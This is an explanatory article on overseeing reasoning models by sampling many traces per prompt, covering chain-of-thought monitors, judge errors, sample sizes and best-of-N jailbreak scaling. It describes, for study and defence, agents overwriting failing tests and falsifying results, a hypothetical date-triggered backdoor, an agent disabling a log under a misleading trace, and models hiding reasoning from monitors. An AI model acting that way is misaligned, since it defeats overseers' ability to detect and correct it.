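# Monitoring many sampled reasoning paths instead of one

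## What a monitor sees in one trace, and what resampling adds

In multi-sample monitoring, a developer oversees an AI model by running it many times from the same prompt and examining all the results, instead of only the one the user receives. It applies mainly to reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A sample is one complete run, including the trace and the answer or actions. Samples from the same prompt can differ in both reasoning and final behaviour, so a model that behaves well in one may behave badly in the next. Drawing more samples (resampling) can reveal deceptive or harmful behaviour that a single reading would probably miss, and can show roughly how often it occurs.

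### How one prompt produces many traces

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts the next step. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

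pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities as they are. Lower values shift probability towards the leading tokens, and higher values spread it out. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the likeliest token every time.

Temperature strongly affects how often rare behaviour appears. Suppose that at one point in a trace the model gives a probability of 0.99 to a token that continues honest work and 0.01 to a token that starts a plan to cheat. At temperature 1, the cheating token comes up about once in 100 draws. At 0.7, it comes up about once in 710. Many systems also use a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting p to 0.95 removes the cheating token altogether. These settings are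 ordinary. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout its experiments on reasoning models. A measured frequency therefore applies only to the prompt and sampling settings used, and a test at one setting can miss a failure that users meet at another.

A trace of several thousand tokens is the outcome of several thousand such draws. Each draw depends on all the earlier ones, so one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the trace, and the probability of the whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its draws. One prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over traces. The per-prompt probability of a harmful event is the chance that one trace sampled from this distribution will show it. Nobody can write down the full distribution, but anyone who can run the model can sample from it. Sampling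 can also start partway through a trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) cuts a trace at chosen points and samples independent continuations to see which answers the model is still likely to reach.

The spread can be wide even on a plain yes-or-no question. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight of the prompts the answers were mixed, with "yes" averaging 46%. The researchers picked the model and the prompts because the answers varied, so the figure is no guide to how unsettled models are in general. Still, anyone who had read one trace from one of those eight prompts would have read a case for interviewing the candidate or a case against, and could not have told from it how often the model decided the other way. (Macar and colleagues go further, and argue that one trace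 is inadequate for interpreting a reasoning model at all.)

Completions of the same prompt often vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers round the result each time they add two numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and the completions differ from that point on. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of that work, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. After Thinking Machines made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

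### Chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning trace along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations, gives this definition and explains why such monitoring might work and why it might stop working. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

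Models can write down intentions that count against them partly because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model's final answer and, in the simplest case, ignores how the trace reads. Training therefore pushes the outputs to look harmless but puts little of that pressure on the trace. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces before doing so.

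They then give two reasons to expect such remarks. The stronger is necessity, because some reasoning can't be done without writing it down. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information up through a fixed number of layers to compute each token, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as written text. A long enough chain of serial steps therefore has to go through the trace, which serves as working memory. If the worst harms need that much planning, some of the planning must appear in writing. The weaker reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A monitor can catch a lot that way, but this tendency can change with training, or when a model has information that someone is reading the trace.

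The position paper by Korbak and colleagues describes several limits of monitoring. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look benign while the incriminating part stays in the model's activations, the internal numbers that never become text. Some dangerous acts also take little reasoning. Developers could make traces less useful for monitoring by rewarding them for looking good, by scaling up training until the language drifts away from readable English, or by adopting architectures that reason without words. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as an addition to other safety research and warn against a false sense of security.

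Developers still rely on reading a model's reasoning, largely because the alternatives scale badly. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, noted that the only general remedy for models that exploit flaws in their grading was to have people watch for it, which becomes impractical as outputs grow longer and more complex. OpenAI had built several layers of monitoring by October 2026, listed in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): probes that read activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text.

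Later evidence has supported the warnings about fragility. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored several frontier models on whether a person could follow the trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and the models did well on both. But in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's testing showed many of the properties behind monitoring weakening, some faster than they had expected. One result bears directly on the argument from necessity. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent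 models are also better at omitting from their traces what researchers tell them to leave out, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models become more capable.

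There is also an older doubt about whether a trace records the computation behind the answer at all. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on grade-school mathematics with the traces swapped between unrelated problems still got 82% of familiar-style problems right, without ever writing a valid trace. The paper does not conclude that the models had no useful internal reasoning, only that a correct answer does not show that the trace before it is valid. A trace is evidence about a run, and sometimes very good evidence, but sampling more traces adds evidence with the same weakness.

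### The acting trace and the extra traces

When a model takes an action, exactly one trace led to it. A monitor that reads this acting trace gets evidence about what the model is doing now. Suppose a coding agent's acting trace contains a plan to overwrite a failed test, and the agent then overwrites it. 500 clean traces sampled afterwards from the same prompt would show that this was unlikely, but they would not excuse it.

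The opposite mistake, treating a bad extra trace as proof that the delivered work is bad, is easier to make. If the acting trace is clean and 3 of 500 extra traces contain the plan, those three runs never reached the user. They suggest that the model produces the plan on this prompt with a probability somewhere near 0.6%. That is perhaps a reason to inspect the delivered work, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

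Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Let p be the per-prompt probability. Let r be the monitor's recall, the share of truly harmful samples that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless samples that it flags by mistake. If the monitor flags the acting trace, the probability that the sample really is harmful is

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If a monitor has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, its flags are right about 8% of the time on a prompt where 1 in 1,000 samples is harmful, and about 96% of the time on a prompt where 1 in 5 is. The trace the model acts on can be the same in both cases. Extra samples make it possible to estimate how often the prompt leads to harmful traces, and therefore how likely a flag is to be right. That estimate has to account for false positives, because in 1,000 samples from the first prompt, the same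 monitor would flag about ten harmless ones for every harmful one.

Extra samples take computation and time, so whoever draws them should know what they are for. One use is testing before release. There is no acting trace at this stage, because the model has not delivered anything to anyone, so the tester measures how often something appears across samples. Developers already run tests that imitate real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" alongside fixed evaluations and monitoring during training.

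Resampling can also help check a live request when the trace behind an action may hide the action's purpose. For example, an agent with access to a company's servers might switch off a log while its trace mentions only "tidying the configuration". If thinking aloud is partly a habit, other runs from the same prompt may spell out a reason that this one left unsaid. And if none of fifty other runs touches the log, the action is odd for the task and deserves a person's attention, whatever the trace contains. If all fifty switch off the log, the result is harder to interpret, because the step may be a normal part of the job or the model may go wrong here every time. Korbak and colleagues mention a related practice, in which even a monitor with many false alarms is usable if resampling takes little compute. In that case, the fresh sample can replace the suspicious action without anyone estimating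 a probability.

The last use of resampling is investigating an incident, when the harm and the trace that caused it are known but it is unclear whether the event was a fluke. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The agents misused that access in a small number of runs. An investigator could have learned what an agent did from the log of one bad run, but would have needed the other runs to learn that most agents had not done it. An investigator can also resample from successive points in the trace to find where the harmful outcome became likely.

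### Rare paths and rare prompts

A failure can be rare because the model seldom samples the reasoning path that leads to it, or because the prompts that trigger it are rare. Resampling a single prompt helps only with the first kind. For example, one hypothetical coding agent falsifies a test result in 1 of every 1,000 runs on any ordinary task, because sampling occasionally leads it down an unusual path. A second works honestly on every prompt dated up to 1 March 2027 and falsifies the result on every prompt dated later. A tester working before that date would rarely use a later-dated prompt, and resampling an earlier-dated one would never reveal the failure.

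If we run each agent 1,000 times on one prompt, the first has about a 63% chance of falsifying at least one result, and that chance approaches 100% with more samples. The second agent's behavior depends on the date in the prompt. It never falsifies a result when the date is in February, so even a million samples would show no failure. With a date in April, the first sample shows the failure and the other 999 are redundant.

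The overall failure rate, which is the average of the per-prompt probabilities, cannot distinguish the two agents. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 different prompts once each, and one of them carries a date after the trigger. Either agent will produce about one failure. Rerunning the failing prompt quickly tells them apart, because the first agent will almost certainly behave and the second will fail again. The difference matters greatly after release, because the first agent keeps failing at a low, steady rate, while the second goes from no failures to failing every user at once when the trigger date passes.

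If the temperature is 0 and the arithmetic is fully repeatable, each prompt produces only one reasoning path, so the probability of any outcome for a given prompt is either 0 or 1. Whether the model fails then depends only on the prompt, so resampling is useless and failures can be found only by searching over prompts.

For an agent, "the same prompt" includes everything the model has read by that point, such as instructions, files, tool output and the date. An investigator who replays an April incident with a placeholder date in January has changed the prompt, and could draw a thousand samples from the second agent without seeing the failure or learning anything about it. The two invented agents are extremes, and some prompts only raise the odds of a failure, say from 1 in a million to 1 in 50. To find those prompts, a tester has to vary the prompt and sample each version many times.

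## Defining the harmful event and deciding how many samples to draw

The number of samples a tester needs per prompt depends on how rare the failure is. The tester first has to define what counts as a failure, and that definition can change the measured rate severalfold.

### From a worry to an event

The tester needs a rule that gives a yes or a no for every sample. A judge, which is a classifier and usually another language model, then decides whether each sample counts as the harmful event. "Deceives the user" is too vague a rule, because two careful people or two judges can read the same optimistic progress report and disagree about whether it was deceptive. For a coding agent, the event might be that the agent says in its final message that all tests passed when one is still failing in the log of the same run. A judge can check the message against the log. This rule misses an agent that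 deletes the failing test and then truthfully reports that every remaining test passes. A tester who worries about that has to define a second event and count it separately.

The rule also catches honest mistakes, because an agent can misread a log. To call a false statement a lie, the judge needs some evidence that the agent had noticed the failure, and that evidence is most likely to be in the trace. The count therefore depends on which part of the sample the judge reads. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, 20 traces contain a plan to hide a failed test. The agent carries out the plan in 12 of those runs and reports the failure in the other 8. In 5 further runs, the final message is false but the trace contains no mention of the failure. A judge that reads only final messages counts 17 events, and one that reads only traces counts 20. The count is 12 if the rule requires both a plan and a false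 message, and 25 if either is enough.

Counting harmful final messages is the natural choice for measuring harm that reaches users. Requiring harm in both the trace and the final message comes closest to measuring deliberate deception, but it undercounts if the model leaves its reasons out of the trace. Counting harmful traces alone includes plans the model didn't carry out, which suits a tester who wants early warning. The tester then has to decide whether to count a trace in which the model considers cheating but rejects it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that its estimation method works whether the judge scores the answer alone or the trace as well, though it doesn't test the method on reasoning models.

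The definition of failure can change how two models compare, even on the same responses. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 safety and security prompts 100 times each at temperature 0 on two open models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, and had GPT-4o mini label every response. Counting only harmful content, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. Also counting responses that lacked an explicit refusal raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of 11. Adding gibberish as well raised GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8% and lowered the ratio to 2.5. The second definition counts an answer that discusses a harmful request in safe, academic terms as a failure unless it contains an explicit refusal, though many people would not call such an answer harmful.

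Judges that give scores need a cut-off too. Angell and colleagues used a judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. In a separate test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they also required the response to be coherent, which keeps gibberish out of the count. Before drawing any samples, a tester should settle these definitions and decide how to handle unreadable output from the judge. Otherwise, the tester can too easily pick the definition that gives the result they prefer.

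### Sample sizes

Take one prompt with per-prompt probability p and assume that the samples are independent. A single sample avoids the event with probability 1 − p, so k samples all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a 1% chance of showing the harmful event (p = 0.01), 100 samples have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and 299 have a 95% chance.

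The same formula gives an upper limit on p when no sample contains the event. Setting (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives k·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/k, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 samples with no event, a tester can rule out a per-prompt probability above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because a higher probability would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. The bound never reaches zero, and a model that fails once in 10,000 runs will usually pass a test of 1,000.

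Seeing an event once is a long way from measuring its rate. Naive sampling estimates p as the number of events divided by k, and the standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/k). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (p·k)) ≈ 1 / √(p·k)

The precision depends on how many events turn up, and the expected number is p·k. Ten events give a relative error of about 32%, and it takes about 100 events to reduce that to 10%.

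| Per-prompt probability | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one event | Samples for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 100 million |

If each trace is 5,000 tokens long, a good chance of seeing the event once on a single prompt requires 3 million samples, or 15 billion tokens. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw samples from an altered model in which the event is common, then correct for the change.

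Their paper also shows how loose an estimate from a few events is. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (The footnote that gives this interval misprints the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the estimate itself.)

These formulas assume that the tester chose k in advance. A tester who instead samples until the first event and reports one divided by the number of samples drawn will badly overstate the rate. When the true rate is 1%, these estimates average about 4.7%. Broadwater warns that shared serving conditions can make repeated outputs resemble one another, which violates independence and makes the usual intervals too narrow.

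### When the judge is wrong

So far the counts have been of true events, but a tester only has the judge's verdicts. If the judge has recall r and false-positive rate f, the expected observed rate is

p·r + (1 − p)·f

Suppose the true rate of harmful samples is 1 in 100,000, and the judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million samples, the judge then flags about 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The observed rate is 1,009 in a million, roughly 100 times the true rate, and fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. If the next version of the model produces harmful samples twice as often, the expected number of flags rises only from 1,009 to 1,018, which is well within the random variation of about 32 either way. Drawing more samples from each version could eventually reveal the difference, but it would not correct the 100-fold overstatement.

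Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the raw count is too high and when it is too low. They write about accuracy scores, but the same algebra applies to harm. The raw count overstates the true rate when p is below f / (f + 1 − r) and understates it when p is above. For the judge in the example, this threshold is about 1%, so the raw count overstates the rate of any event rarer than that.

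A tester who knows r and f can solve for p:

p = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. In the example, the formula returns exactly 1 in 100,000, but a tester who used 0.11% for f instead of 0.10% would get a negative rate.

Estimating f that precisely is hard because testers do it by running the judge on calibration sets labelled by people, which tend to be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs taken from different peer reviews were similar, and calibrated it on 164 pairs. The judge identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Even if it had made no errors on those 94, the rule of three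 would still have put the upper bound on that rate at about 3%. In the worked example, people would have to label about 10 million harmless samples by hand to bring the standard error of f down to 1 in 100,000, which is as large as the rate being measured.

When the event is rare, nearly all the labelling effort should go into harmless samples, because the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give weights the uncertainty in f by (1 − p)² and the uncertainty in r by only p². *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because r − f is then small. It also notes that anyone who reuses one calibration set for several models is assuming that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

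Human review of the flagged samples works much better than the formula here. If people check all 1,009 flags and judge them correctly, they remove the false positives and leave 9 confirmed events. This takes about 34 hours at two minutes per flag. The estimate is still 10% too low because nobody reviews the harmful sample that the judge missed, but it is no longer 100 times too high.

Dividing by the judge's recall would also correct for the harmful samples it misses, but recall is hard to measure for a rare event. If reviewers check 3,000 unflagged samples and find no harmful ones, they have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and that limit is 100 times the rate in question. The alternative is to test the judge on harmful samples that people or models have made for the purpose, which assumes that natural ones are no harder to spot. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently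 capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge. Reviewing flagged samples would not correct for those misses.

### What testers found when they sampled again

Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. They used no jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training) and compared one answer per request at temperature 0 with 10,000 at temperature 1.

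| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more. A developer who compared the two using only a few samples could easily have picked the one that fails on more requests when sampled many times.

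The right-hand column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request counts the same whether half of its answers were harmful or only one in 10,000. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of samples, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

A count of this kind is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a request that never drew a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The Olmo result suggests the actual rate is lower. Even if all of Olmo's 17.9% came from false alarms spread evenly across requests, the false-positive rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B would account for about 18% of requests, far below 74%. The judge may err more often on some models than on others, but most of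 the rise is probably real.

Other researchers have used far fewer samples per prompt and more prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model ran each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). A judge labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. The average was 24.9%, which fell to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, so over half of the prompts with changing labels varied only between those two. Requests for copyrighted text, where it is arguable whether complying does any harm, were by far the least stable group, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable by Larsen's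 threshold.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the majority label of its prompt's 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per prompt, depending on the temperature. That is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but the majority label is the wrong measure for rare harm. If a prompt draws 19 refusals and one full compliance, its majority label is "refusal", and a tester who sees only one of the refusals matches that label but misses the compliance. Even ten refusals in ten samples are compatible with a compliance rate as high as 26%.

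Failures and flips persist at temperature 0. Larsen found that the share of prompts whose label changed across five supposedly identical runs ranged from 4.9% for Gemma 3 12B to 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B. The rounding effects that Thinking Machines described explain part of this, since Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses for only 17.6% of prompts. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1, explains some of the rest, because it sometimes gave different labels to responses that matched byte for byte. This happened on 1 of the 643 prompts with identical responses for Llama but on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so reusing one calibration set for several models is risky.

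The rates also changed with the judge. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both labelled the same set of about 35,000 responses. Llama classified 5.6% of them as full compliance, and Haiku classified 8.3% that way.

Broadwater's study, also at temperature 0, compared 3 samples per prompt with 100 on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. With 3 samples, GPT-OSS and Gemma looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100, their failure rates under the broadest definition were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples hides real differences between models.

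The number of samples can't explain a gap that large, though, because an average over 3 samples per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100. On the benchmark's scale, which gives half credit for a response that neither refuses nor does harm, Gemma's 100-sample labels convert to a score of about 0.88, well below 0.978. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, perhaps the scoring. More samples do raise the share of prompts that fail at least once, and that share went up for all four models.

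In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater reports that most failure estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough when several per cent of samples fail. If a prompt's failure probability is 0.0001 per sample, 50 samples have a 0.5% chance of including a failure, so the estimate will almost always settle at zero.

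Most of the models in these studies are small, and all are well behind the current best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

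Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The score also mixes variation between runs with variation between wordings. The test gives no rate for harmful behaviour, because it measures correctness and because Kelly and colleagues built its questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong. It does show that the strongest models are still inconsistent on tasks where inconsistency would be surprising.

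### More prompts or more samples per prompt

With a budget of 1,000 samples, a tester could run 1,000 prompts once each or 20 prompts 50 times each. To estimate an average rate over many prompts, the first is better. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the reason for a related estimate, and the same algebra applies to a failure rate. If T is the total number of samples and M the number per prompt, the variance of the estimated average is

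(M·V_between + V_within) / T

where V_between measures how much the per-prompt probabilities differ from one another and V_within is the average random variation among samples from one prompt. Raising M increases the first term and leaves the second alone, so M = 1 is best as long as new prompts are available and cost nothing extra.

Suppose that 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 1%. Running 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points and almost certainly produces at least one failure. Running 20 prompts 50 times each gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is larger than the failure rate, and there is a two-in-three chance that none of the 20 prompts is one that can fail.

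*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and attributed about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. It recommends spending the budget on new questions first, then on new wordings once the questions run out. The variance in harmful behaviour may be distributed differently, but the failures in Broadwater's companion paper were also concentrated in a small subset of prompts.

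A tester needs depth (many samples per prompt) when the question is about particular prompts, such as whether a prompt that failed once will fail every time. Depth is also the only option when the list of prompts is short and fixed, such as a set of high-stakes tasks that an agent will perform every day, or when the tester cares more about the worst prompt than the average one.

A tester can also decide during the test which prompts to sample more. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, keep a probability distribution for each prompt's rate and update it after every sample. If the distribution starts as Beta(α, β), after r events in n samples it becomes Beta(α + r, β + n − r). They want to count the prompts whose rate is above some threshold, so they draw the next sample from the prompt where it should most reduce the uncertainty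 about that count. The updates remain valid however the tester chooses the next prompt, so the tester doesn't need to fix the number of samples in advance.

On two benchmarks of agent tasks, run with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, this took 43% to 44% fewer samples than spreading them evenly. On 100 harmful requests put to GPT-4o mini, it hardly helped, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. Rare failures are likely to look like the second case, at least until the first failure appears.

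For a new model, it makes sense to start with one sample on each of as many prompts as possible, then resample the prompts that failed and a random selection of those that didn't. The random selection helps catch prompts that fail too rarely to show up in one try. When estimating the failure rate for a prompt that failed, the tester should leave out the sample that got it chosen, or the estimate will be too high.

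## What repeated jailbreak attempts show about rare responses

Jailbreak researchers have counted rare responses over thousands of attempts per request and found a formula for how the count grows. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024) varied the prompt at random on each attempt and counted a harmful request as a success once any attempt drew a harmful response. After 10,000 attempts the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

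The rate climbed along a smooth curve. If N is the number of attempts, then roughly

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between models. Once the success rate is near 100%, the left side almost equals the share of requests that have produced no harmful response yet, so that share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b), which is a power law. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly away from the formula, towards faster success. The researchers also noted that a classifier with fewer false positives could give a more accurate picture at large N.

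In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) fitted the constants to these results and got a = 3.64 and b = 0.395 for GPT-4o. With these values, the formula gives success rates of 55% after 100 attempts, 79% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. The last figure is close to the 89% that *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports. Halving the share of requests that have not yet succeeded takes about six times as many attempts.

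### Why the average follows a power law

If a single request has a fixed probability p of success on each attempt, the chance of no success in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. At p = 1%, this chance halves every 69 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and on 128 competition mathematics problems that small open models had attempted 10,000 times each. Every request and problem followed the exponential curve, and the power law appeared only in the averages across them.

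This happens because p differs from one request to the next. After k attempts, most requests with p well above 1/k have already produced a harmful response, and most with p well below 1/k haven't. At large k, almost all the remaining requests therefore have a very small p, and the average can fall only as fast as those requests produce their first harmful response.

A Beta distribution makes this exact. Kher and colleagues used one to express uncertainty about a single prompt's rate, but here it describes how the rates vary across requests. Its density is

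f(p) = p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To get the average chance of no success, multiply f(p) by (1 − p)^k and integrate over p. The multiplication only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta function:

average of (1 − p)^k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

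Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large k, the second bracket approaches k^(−α). The average chance of no success therefore shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), although it shrinks exponentially for each individual request.

A Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5 has a mean of α / (α + β) = 1%. The table compares a set of requests whose probabilities follow this distribution with one in which every request has a probability of exactly 1%.

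| Attempts per request | Success rate if probabilities vary (mean 1%) | Success rate if every request is at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 43% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 93% | nearly 100% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two sets. In the varied set, about a third of the requests have a probability above 1%, but a quarter are below 0.1% and 8% are below 0.01%. These low-probability requests slow the curve.

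Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each request in the varied set and wants to estimate the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Assuming every request has the average probability gives nearly 100%. Treating each request's observed frequency as its true probability gives about 43%, because any request with no success in the first 100 attempts gets a probability of zero. The true rate is 78%. Out of every 100 requests, 57 produce no harmful response in the first 100 attempts, but about 36 of those 57 produce one by the thousandth.

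The power law doesn't depend on the Beta distribution, which is only a convenient choice. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of probabilities near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). The rest of the distribution affects only the early part of the curve. For the commercial models in the best-of-N data, the fitted exponents on text prompts ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

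The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was an exception. Its success rate rose faster than any power law. All 159 requests produced a harmful response within the 10,000 attempts, so no group of requests with probabilities near zero slowed the rise in the average.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that in any finite test set, the average must eventually follow the exponential curve of the hardest request, once all the others have produced a harmful response. On this view, a curve that suddenly steepens may only show that the tester is running out of requests.

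The best-of-N data have a flaw that affects the fitted exponents. Schaeffer and colleagues explain in an appendix that the original researchers stopped working on a request after its first success and ran attempts in batches of 60, so the attempts weren't fully independent. Stopping at the first success biases simple rate estimates upwards. Schaeffer and colleagues regard the effect as a small correction to their account, and the mathematics problems don't share the flaw because each had a fixed 10,000 attempts.

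### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so testers would like to make 100 and extrapolate. They usually plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly. The tester calculates all the points from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The straight line also assumes a power law that holds only for large numbers of attempts, while the tester has data only for small numbers. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

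They instead fit a Beta distribution to the raw counts, because a request with 0 successes in 100 attempts may still have a small chance of success. They also give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, since easy requests provide little information about the distribution near zero. On harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming problems, their predictions came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

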